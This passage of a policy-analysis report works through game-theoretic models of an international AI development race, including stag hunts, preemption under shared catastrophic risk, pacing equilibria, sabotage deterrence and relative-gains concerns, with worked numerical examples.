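The American half of the argument is better supported because senators answered for themselves, but they may not have answered candidly. In both games a country prefers mutual disarmament to a mutual build-up. The games differ in whether it would rather keep its weapons if its rival disarmed, and a politician who would prefer that has good reason not to admit it. The Soviet half depends on how well the stand-ins represented Soviet decision-makers, and on public declarations that may have been propaganda.

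An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher sets the payoffs. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) placed people in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and varied the strategy they faced. Keeping to the status quo sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both games. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs would lead one to expect this difference, because a conciliatory move can correct a false belief about the rival without removing a real temptation to exploit the rival's restraint.

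### Why good offers meet suspicion

Words may do less than actions to correct a false belief, because people often judge an offer by who makes it. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because it comes from an adversary. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in California about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

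Some of this discount may be reasonable. Governments rarely propose deals that harm them, so a rival's proposal is evidence that the deal suits the rival. That would be enough to reject it in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game a deal that suits the rival may also suit you. Rejecting it for that reason assumes that the game is zero-sum. The inference can also badly mislead people. Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written, and participants liked it less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

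Gorbachev met similar suspicion outside the laboratory. A declassified American document from 1986 in the Reagan Library records that European and American audiences generally reacted to his arms proposals "with cynicism", and that he had complained openly about not being taken seriously. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing their land-based intermediate-range missiles, so Gorbachev was more willing to disarm than many people had thought. But the treaty let each country carry out inspections on the other's territory, so its success does not mean that the United States should have taken the earlier offers on trust.

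### When distrust is correct

Some rivals do hide their aims. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which the convention had no means of detecting. Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of adversaries restraining themselves in the face of a shared danger, but anyone who suspected the Soviet government of cheating was right, whether or not they understood the psychology of distrust.

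The stag hunt also shows why a country's promise of restraint is weak evidence unless its rival can check it or the country would lose something by breaking it. When c is 25, a rival's restraint raises a country's payoff from 19 to 60 if the country holds back, and from 35 to 51 if it races. The country therefore has a reason to promise restraint even if it plans to race, because the promise may persuade its rival to hold back. Aumann made this point about the stag hunt in 1990.

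Governments can also trust a rival too much. Jervis (1988) warns that misperception can make leaders think that war is inevitable and that they must strike first, but can also make them see a very dangerous policy as safe. Britain and France underestimated Hitler's ambitions in the 1930s, and reassuring him further would have made matters worse. The psychological experiments suggest that people lean towards suspicion on average, but an average across participants doesn't show what a particular government wants.

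The 64% threshold already accounts for an argument that defenders of distrust make, that one mistake is more harmful than the other. In the example, a government loses 16 if it holds back and its rival races, but only 9 if it races and its rival holds back. The threshold is 16/(16 + 9), and it would be 50% if the losses were equal. A government that thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back, but lowers the figure to 60% to be safe, counts the same danger twice and will race when its own evidence favours restraint.

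According to an article in The New York Review of Books from the period of the SALT arms talks, American officials tended to treat worst-case predictions of Soviet strength as probable, and then demanded weapons to match. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this, arguing that American intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet forces. Even if he was right, the remedy would have been a more accurate forecast, because decision-makers cannot tell how much caution they have already applied if the forecast includes a hidden safety margin.

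A government also has to weigh caution about the rival against caution about the technology. If it thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back, it should race if c is 25 but hold back if c is 40, because the threshold then falls to 16/40, or 40%. Someone who assumes the worst about the other country's intentions but is optimistic about the shared danger is being cautious about only one of the two risks.

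## Timing: when shared risk slows a race and when it does not

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose once, before the race begins, whether to race or hold back. A developer that is already racing must instead decide whether to deploy a system now or spend longer making it safe, while a rival faces the same decision. In some models of this decision, the prospect of a worse disaster makes both sides more careful, but in others it makes no difference.

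### Leading, following and the loss that cancels

The bleakest model is David Tan's, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan revised in May 2026. Two countries are close to building AGI. The one that deploys it first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and each country suffers a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

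Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not contain D.

Suppose I is 10, S is 0.1 and π is 0.7. The table shows how valuable AGI has to be before a country would rather lead than follow, before the leader can expect to gain by deploying, and before the two countries together can expect to gain.

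| Loss from a disaster (D) | Leading beats following | Leader breaks even | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9 | 63.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 17.9 | 111.1 | 185.7 |

Tan calls the values between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a country would rather deploy than follow, even though it expects to lose by deploying. If V is 40 and D is 100, for example, the leader expects −14.8 and the follower −27.2. Doubling D doubles the region, but only because the break-even value rises, and the countries deploy no sooner than before.

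### The rival who deploys anyway

If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −14.8. D cancels only because the comparison between leading and following leaves out this outcome. Tan leaves it out on purpose, arguing that once a race is under way, each side should take the rival's acceleration as given, not as a choice its own restraint could influence.

The choice depends heavily on how sure a country is that its rival will deploy. Suppose it thinks that if it waits, the rival will deploy with probability p, and otherwise nobody will. Waiting is then worth −27.2p, so deploying is better only if p is above 54%. That threshold rises to 78% when D is 200 and to 96% when D is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore makes a country more cautious, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

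Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But in the nuclear case, Tan gives a country that waits a payoff of 0, reasoning that the rival's fear of retaliation keeps the peace. If waiting were worth 0 in the AGI race, D would deter deployment there too. A country defeated by AGI might be unable to retaliate, but a rival could also hold back because it fears its own AGI. Whether it would do so is the point in dispute.

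The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for a policy audience. In that version, governments race because they regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The equations don't describe that motive, since in the example a follower whose rival deploys a safe AGI gets 4, slightly more than if nobody deploys. A country that considered defeat as bad as extinction would have a much stronger reason to race, one that didn't depend on the cancellation.

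The timing of the rival's deployment also matters. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, but the comparison between leading and following uses the payoffs at a single moment. Suppose a country's restraint led its rival to deploy later, when π had reached 0.8. With V at 40 and D at 200, following would then be worth −36.8, compared with −44.8 for leading now, so the country would do better to let its rival go first.

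A danger that falls only on the reckless does not cancel either. In the laboratory race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, a setback hurt only the player who had cut corners. If players had to commit to one choice for the whole race, playing Unsafe would be the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was below about 52%, and playing Safe the only one when it was above about 92%, with both possible in between. Above 92%, a player does better to be safe even against a rival who is certain to be reckless. (This is the logic behind Tan's proposal to make the leader liable for an unsafe deployment.)

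### Believing that you are the safer developer

Countries and companies may also disagree about who is more likely to make AGI safely. If a developer puts its own chance of doing so at π₁ and its rival's at π₂, the advantage of leading over following includes an extra term, D(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the saviour premium. D no longer cancels, and for a developer that thinks itself safer, a larger D increases the advantage of leading.

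In the example, suppose a developer rates itself at 0.7 and its rival at 0.65. When D is 100, the value of AGI at which it would deploy first drops from 17.9 to 8.8. When D is 200, it drops to zero, so the developer would deploy a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying one. The people who worry most about a disaster then have the most reason to hurry. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, although they can't both be right. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several AI company leaders.

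The same term gives a developer a reason to wait if it thinks its rival is safer. With the ratings reversed to 0.65 for itself and 0.7 for the rival, and D at 100, the trigger rises to about 29. Independent evidence that a rival's safety work is better could therefore slow a developer down, if the developer believed it.

Many people expect a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to frighten developers into cooperating. Tan predicts that it would have little effect because it would only raise estimates of D. But it would probably also lower estimates of π, which, unlike D, does not cancel. If π fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the trigger in the original example would rise from 17.9 to 25. A warning shot could also change what each side expects the other to do, which the model holds fixed.

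### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms respond to each other throughout. It examines when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Several AI company leaders called for pacing in September 2026.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full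 speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does.

If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. A stream of profits that grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) per unit of current profit to a firm that discounts the future at rate r, and a constant risk of disaster, h, acts like extra discounting. So pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)). Mutual pacing is at least as good as mutual racing if

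h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The risk must be at least as large as the extra growth that racing brings. If the risk rises with the gap, h is the constant risk that would make racing just as unattractive.

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety work advances at half the speed of racing. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace, and the model has three regions.

| Yearly risk from racing (h) | Which strategies are equilibria |
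|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

Below 5%, the firms race because they earn more that way, and better communication would not change that. Between 5% and 15%, they are in a drawn-out stag hunt in which both would earn more by pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case of a leading firm whose rival will never slow down. By dropping to the speed of safety work, the leader gives up half of its 30% growth but removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system. When the risk is above 15%, even a brief slowdown of this kind benefits the leader, so racing under all circumstances cannot be an equilibrium. Tan's follower cannot remove the danger by slowing down, because waiting never makes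 the rival's deployment safer.

With faster safety work, a smaller risk is enough to rule out permanent racing. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 2% and 6%, and a risk of 10% would be enough. But if the risk grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work almost keeps up, because the gap then widens so slowly that racing is not very dangerous.

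The firms' decision to pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. In this model, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up. If the yearly risk is 10% and the firms discount the future at 15%, two firms that are level with each other and follow the pacing strategy will pause if safety work needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because a pause would give up too much growth and leave them exposed for too long. Firms that would have kept to a safe pace from the start may therefore be unwilling to return to one later.

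These firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a lag, when the firm deploys the result. A firm can then secretly speed up and race for the length of the lag before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't eliminate the first firm's lead, so the first firm earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

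The effect of the lag depends on the level of risk. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace even if everything is visible at once. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing holds only up to a certain lag, and that limit is shorter when the risk is lower, so secrecy does the most damage where the case for pacing is already weak. In the example with a 15% discount rate, the limit is almost six years if the yearly risk is 10%, but only one year if the risk is 6%.

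The model may understate the damage. In it, hidden progress brings neither profit nor danger until deployment, and a secret lead stops growing once the rival races too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the American think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could grow very quickly once one side automates AI research. If so, a lag of a few months might make secret racing worthwhile. An AI system used internally to help build its successor could also be dangerous before any customer uses it.

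In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related problem in which stopping is permanent and ends all further danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where another step would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If the rival is slow to learn that the firm has stopped, it may not stop in time. Then there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is eventually certain.

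They also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, which is close to what Tan assumes about everyone. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, the firms might stop immediately or never. If it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can backfire when trust is intermediate, because each firm loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores the incentive to stop first.

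### Knowing who is ahead

In a model where the highest score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model that also includes luck, which matters less the higher the race's decisiveness, m. When m is 1, a state that gives up a tenth of its possible precautions to go faster raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 52%. The same step raises it to 65% when m is 6, and to 88% when m is 20.

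More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness is most dangerous when the states are nearly level, and secrecy leads weak states to gamble. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer when m is above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of the real Soviet capability might have prevented a dangerous race.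 This is plausible, but the episode does not fit their model of secrecy very well. States in that model don't know their rival's capability but are right about the odds. The Air Force was wrong, so the episode is closer to the misperceptions that Jervis described.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests how decisiveness can change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the American project became faster and more secretive. The outbreak of war could also explain much of that change.

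### Waiting to learn

States in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait while they learn to use the technology more safely. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The disaster would hurt both states, as in Tan's model, but here a higher risk can make them hold back.

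In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states use it immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version.

Making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. If researchers cut the risk from 21% to 16%, states that had been waiting would start to deploy it. Larger improvements reduce the overall danger, and so do small ones when states are already deploying their most powerful version.

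Stafford and colleagues always report the equilibrium with the lowest chance of disaster, so these results show what restraint is possible and not what states would necessarily do. In the middle range of risk, states hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that among states that know each other's capabilities, a near tie is the dangerous case. Stafford and colleagues find that a near tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working. When there is a clear leader, the laggard gambles because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then take more risk to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it has a reasonable chance of mastering the technology first.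 The disagreement is over whether a state that is level with its rival has time to wait.

### Sabotage as a threat and as a habit

A state that fears its rival's AGI may try to stop the rival instead of deploying first or following. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and knowing this, no state would make one.

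If the threat worked, it would undermine the assumption behind Tan's result, because a country that waited would no longer have to expect its rival to deploy. The shared danger would also no longer cancel out, because a country considering sabotage compares a world in which its rival deploys with one in which nobody does. In the earlier example with V at 40, the rival's deployment leaves the follower 27.2 worse off when D is 100 and 57.2 worse off when D is 200. A country would therefore accept a larger risk of retaliation to prevent a worse disaster.

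Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about sabotage. Root starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

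The two proposals differ in whether restraint protects a state. Deterrence requires each state both to attack a rival that bids for dominance and to leave alone one that does not. If sabotage benefits a state whatever its rival does, as in Root's starting game, a rival that holds back will be sabotaged anyway and so has no reason to hold back.

IAPS argues that, from China's point of view, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better than one that gave the United States a decisive advantage. If the Chinese government fears both outcomes, evidence that the American system was safe would not remove its motive for sabotage. The government would also need assurance about how the United States intended to use the system.

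Sabotage also has to come in time. IAPS expects China to monitor American AI development closely, but a state that could hide its progress until it had a large lead might escape sabotage, or use the lead to sabotage its rivals first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors a combination of mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience over threats of preventive war.

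### The facts that would decide between these models

The most important unknown is what each side would do if the other visibly waited. Tan's result requires near-certainty that the rival would deploy. The best evidence against it would be a developer delaying a valuable system for safety and its rival doing the same. A rival that used the delay to overtake would support Tan's result, although a single case could not show whether it acted from greed or fear.

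The value of a pause also depends on how safety research progresses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. This is closer to the truth if safety researchers mainly need time. If they learn mostly by studying more capable systems, a pause would slow their work too, and pacing would be less attractive than the model implies. It also matters whether the danger comes from building new systems or from having them, since stopping would end the first danger but still leave years of exposure to the second.

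For the cutoffs, the relevant risk is the *extra* yearly risk from running ahead of safety work, which developers would have to compare with the extra growth in profit or power that racing brings. How long a developer can hide its progress is easier to establish, at least for an outside evaluator with access to its internal models.

Decisiveness is hard to measure directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring states' beliefs about it from how confidently those states expect rapid progress. In 2023 the researchers warned that hype about AI might make a race more dangerous than the facts justified. AI has since advanced much faster than the experts they cited had expected, so the same confidence would now be less mistaken, and openness about who is ahead might be riskier.

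The answers may also change during a single race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages, because a leader that sees its rival is years behind has time for safety work. Near the end, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and deploy whatever it has. If so, an agreement to pace development would be easiest to keep while nobody is close to AGI. Rivals who waited for proof of the danger before negotiating might by then have reached the stage at which Tan's assumption holds.

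## Being first as the prize: rank, prestige and relative gains

In the models described so far, countries want to build AGI first mainly for the wealth or security it would bring. Some people also want their country to be first for its own sake. A contest for rank really is zero-sum, because only one country can be first, whereas two countries can both become richer or safer. The more the competitors care about rank compared with everything else, the closer the whole AI race comes to being zero-sum.

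### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Economic growth can produce more cars but not more Rembrandts, so the Rembrandts go to whoever is richest.

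The economist Robert Frank uses "positional good" differently, for goods that people value mainly by comparison with what others have. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of a suit for a job interview, which has to look better than the other candidates' suits. This report uses the term more narrowly still, for goods whose value lies in rank, so that one holder can rise only if another falls. Being the world's leading AI power is a positional good in this sense, while a cure discovered with AI is not.

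Competition for positional goods often leaves the competitors worse off as a group. If every applicant for three jobs spends two more years in education, there are still only three jobs, and everyone has lost two years. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares this to an arms race between two countries that divide their money between weapons and consumption. Each country minds being poorer than its rival, but it minds being less well armed much more, because it could lose its independence. Both therefore overspend on weapons, and neither becomes safer. If they minded falling behind in consumption just as much, these concerns would cancel out and there would be no arms race. By the same reasoning, a country that wants to lead in AI capabilities but not in AI safety will put too much effort into capabilities.

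Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how much people care about relative position. They asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. In a survey published in 1998, about half chose the lower income. In another, published in 2005, 33% chose it, and 48% did when the researchers multiplied all the incomes by four.

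According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog summary of the 2005 survey, respondents also cared more about relative position for public goods than for private ones, and cared least about it for things like health and safety. People might therefore care a lot about their country's rank in AI and still judge the danger from AI in absolute terms.

These answers depend on what respondents know. *Status Buying Responses in a Survey of Students* reports that most American undergraduates preferred high status to high purchasing power, but that this majority disappeared when they had better information about the societies they were choosing between. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that, judging by their actual choices, people care more about real income than relative income.

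People may also want rank for practical reasons. Frank points out that American families who spend less on housing than their neighbours may have to send their children to worse schools. Such a family might choose a lower income and a higher rank without caring about status. Similarly, a government may want to lead in AI for the sake of leading or for the security it expects to gain.

### The relative-gains debate

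Political scientists argued over a similar question in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some held that states could cooperate for mutual benefit as long as international institutions discouraged cheating. Joseph Grieco replied in 1988 that a state must also worry about its partner gaining more, because the partner could later become an enemy and use those gains against it. In Grieco's formula, a state with payoff V whose partner gets W values the outcome at V − k(W − V), where k measures how much the state cares about the gap.

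Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concerns about relative gains do much less to prevent cooperation when there are more than two states. Suppose each state values a deal only by its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals. If there are only two states and a deal gives them 10 each, it is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to both. If there is a third state that gets nothing, the deal is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to each partner, because both gain more than the outsider.

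This is less encouraging for an agreement to avoid an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would hurt all three states equally, avoiding it benefits the outsider as much as the partners, so the deal is again worth nothing to states that care only about how they compare with others. If the partners' restraint also lets the outsider catch up, the deal leaves them worse off by that measure.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why states would care about relative gains. In his model, they care only about their own payoffs, but a state that becomes strong enough may attack. If an attacker would lose little by going to war, a deal that gives the other side more is dangerous. If an attacker would lose a great deal, even the stronger side will not start a war, so states can accept unequal deals. How much states worry about relative gains therefore depends on their circumstances, and technology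 can change it.

Nuclear deterrence means that a major war between the United States and China would be disastrous for both, which should make it easier for each to accept unequal gains. AI could weaken that reassurance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help a country find its rival's missiles and submarines, or disable its command systems before it can respond. They note that even a mistaken belief that a rival could do this might undermine deterrence.

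### Counting a rival's gain as a loss

Abraham and colleagues' model can include relative gains by subtracting k times the rival's payoff from a country's own. k ranges from 0, where the country ignores the rival's payoff, to 1, where it counts the rival's gain as an equal loss to itself. This is Grieco's formula on a different scale, and his k of 1 corresponds to a k of 0.5 in this model.

The table uses the earlier example with a shared catastrophic cost, c, of 25.

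| Outcome for a country | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value if k = 0.5 | Value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| It races alone | 51 | 19 | 41.5 | 32 |
| Both race | 35 | 35 | 17.5 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 19 | 51 | −6.5 | −32 |

When k is 0, the game is a stag hunt, as before. When k is 0.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 17.5 instead of the 30 they would get if neither raced, so they are worse off even by their own competitive standards. When k is 1, the game is strictly competitive, and no agreement would be better for both than racing.

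Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's expected prize by 16 and lowers the rival's by 16, which together are worth 16(1 + k) to the country. Racing also costs each country c. The country counts the rival's loss as a partial gain, so this cost is worth only c(1 − k) to it. Racing therefore pays if

c < 16(1 + k)/(1 − k)

The limit is 16 when k is 0 and 48 when k is 0.5. When k is 1, racing pays at any c.

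A fairly small k, anything above 0.22 if c is 25, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody who prefers $50,000 to $100,000 in Solnick and Hemenway's question behaves as if k were at least 0.29. Smaller values still make restraint more fragile. With k at 0.1, a country has to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself, compared with 64% when k is 0.

One country with a high k is enough to start a race. A country with a k of 0.5 will race, and its rival's best reply is to race too, even if the rival doesn't care about rank. A country may also race because it wrongly believes that its rival has a high k.

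Taken literally, a k of 1 is hard to believe. In the table, a country with such preferences gets 0 whether both countries hold back or both race, even if c is large enough to mean the destruction of both. Probably no government is indifferent between those outcomes.

The formula produces this oddity because it lets the rival's losses in a disaster offset a country's own. A government could badly want to be ahead and still find a disaster just as bad when it also ruins the rival. If k applies only to the prize and not to the disaster, a country does better by racing when c is below 16(1 + k). This threshold is 24 when k is 0.5 and 32 when k is 1. At a c of 25, two countries with a k of 0.5 would then still be in a stag hunt, though each would have to be 96% sure that the other would hold back.

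Solnick and Hemenway's finding about health and safety favours this second version. So does the space race. Only one country could be first to land people on the Moon, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely for that prestige. But in 1967, two years before the landing, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit. In *Beyond the Space Race*, a commentary for the American think tank Stimson Center, Scott credits the race with eventually helping to bring about the treaty. The two governments could evidently compete for rank and still agree to limit a common danger. However, the ban did not require either of them to slow its Moon programme, whereas slowing AI development might require a country to give up the lead.

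An analyst also risks counting the same motive twice. Abraham and colleagues already include influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage in the value of being first. If those are a government's only reasons for wanting to lead, they belong in A and B, the payoffs for coming first and second, and the government's k should be zero.

### The case for leading that does not depend on rank

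The best arguments for trying to win the AI race are about what a lead would make possible. The most important is the military argument that AGI could give the leading country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate the world. A country with that advantage could defeat or coerce any other, including one with nuclear weapons. Even a government that cared nothing for prestige would have strong reasons to prevent a rival from getting such power.

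A small lead might also grow quickly if the leader's AI systems help build better ones, a process that supporters of racing often call an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country only months behind could therefore be left behind permanently. On this view, a country can't wait to see how dangerous its rival's lead becomes, because by then it will be too late to catch up.

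The leader may also set technical standards that other countries have to adopt. Its companies then sell products that already fit the standard, while foreign companies pay to adapt theirs. But this advantage is only partly zero-sum. Countries that use compatible systems can trade and share tools more easily, so two rivals may both prefer sharing either side's standard to having two, as in the game theory model called the battle of the sexes.

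The most widely felt argument may be the fear of living under a rival's political system. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections elsewhere and make its rule permanent. This fear is about how people would live, not about losing first place. Chinese leaders could likewise fear American domination without caring about China's rank.

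In Abraham and colleagues' model, such fears lower B, the value of coming second. Suppose B falls from 20 to −60 because the loser would have to live under the winner's rule. Racing is then worthwhile when c is below 32, instead of below 16. If c is 25, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither cares about rank.

This seems to contradict *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which found that fear of defeat can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the two define restraint differently. In the forum post, restraint means not building superintelligence, so nobody is defeated. In the RAND model, it means continuing towards AGI more slowly, and one country still comes second. An agreement to slow down therefore leaves the fear of defeat in place, while an agreement not to build removes it for as long as both sides keep to it.

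Supporters of racing also point out that the sooner AGI arrives, the sooner it could cure diseases and make people richer. That is a reason to want AGI quickly, but a patient benefits from a cure whichever country discovers it. These benefits are a reason to be first only if the winner would keep them to itself.

### How large a lead has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether building AGI first would bring a decisive advantage, since the winner would also need a large lead. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but the rival in a close race would have a system almost as good. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

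A large lead may be hard to keep. Rivals can learn from a leading company's published methods, train their own systems on its model's answers, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which stopping a determined attack by a major state requires level 5. AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025. A rival that expected to be dominated could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

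An intelligence explosion might overcome these obstacles by making the leader's progress too fast for anyone to copy. But the same speed would make it harder for the leader to control its systems, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. Faster progress therefore may not always make victory more valuable. A decisive advantage is still possible, because a government might move very fast and keep control.

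Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with payoffs that start as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the extra dangers of a race. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing assume. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

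With those numbers, a country doesn't yet have a reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If its rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore race. Any concern for rank also restores the prisoner's dilemma. With k at 0.1, mutual restraint is worth 2.7, while racing alone is worth 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers. They say human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint, and they argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Their case against racing needs at least one of these two points, because doubts about a decisive advantage are not enough on their own.

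Scott doubts that there is anything to win. The space race had definite milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, but AI development is continuous and researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. An advantage from being first may therefore be short-lived. But a temporary lead can matter even without a recognised finish line. If a country could use a six-month lead to disable its rival's defences, it would matter little that the rival would otherwise have caught up in the seventh month.

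### Inventing AI and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a technology matters less to national power than spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies technologies with many uses, such as machine tools and computers. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread new methods of machine production more widely across its industries, helped by its many trained engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in several electronics industries but did not overtake the American economy, which adopted computers more widely.

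In Abraham and colleagues' terms, this suggests that coming second could be worth almost as much as coming first if the second country is good at adopting AI. If B were 60 instead of 20, with A still at 100, the limit on c would fall from 16 to 8 when k is 0, and from 48 to 24 when k is 0.5. At a c of 25, just above the limit of 24, even countries that care about rank enough to have a k of 0.5 would be in a stag hunt.

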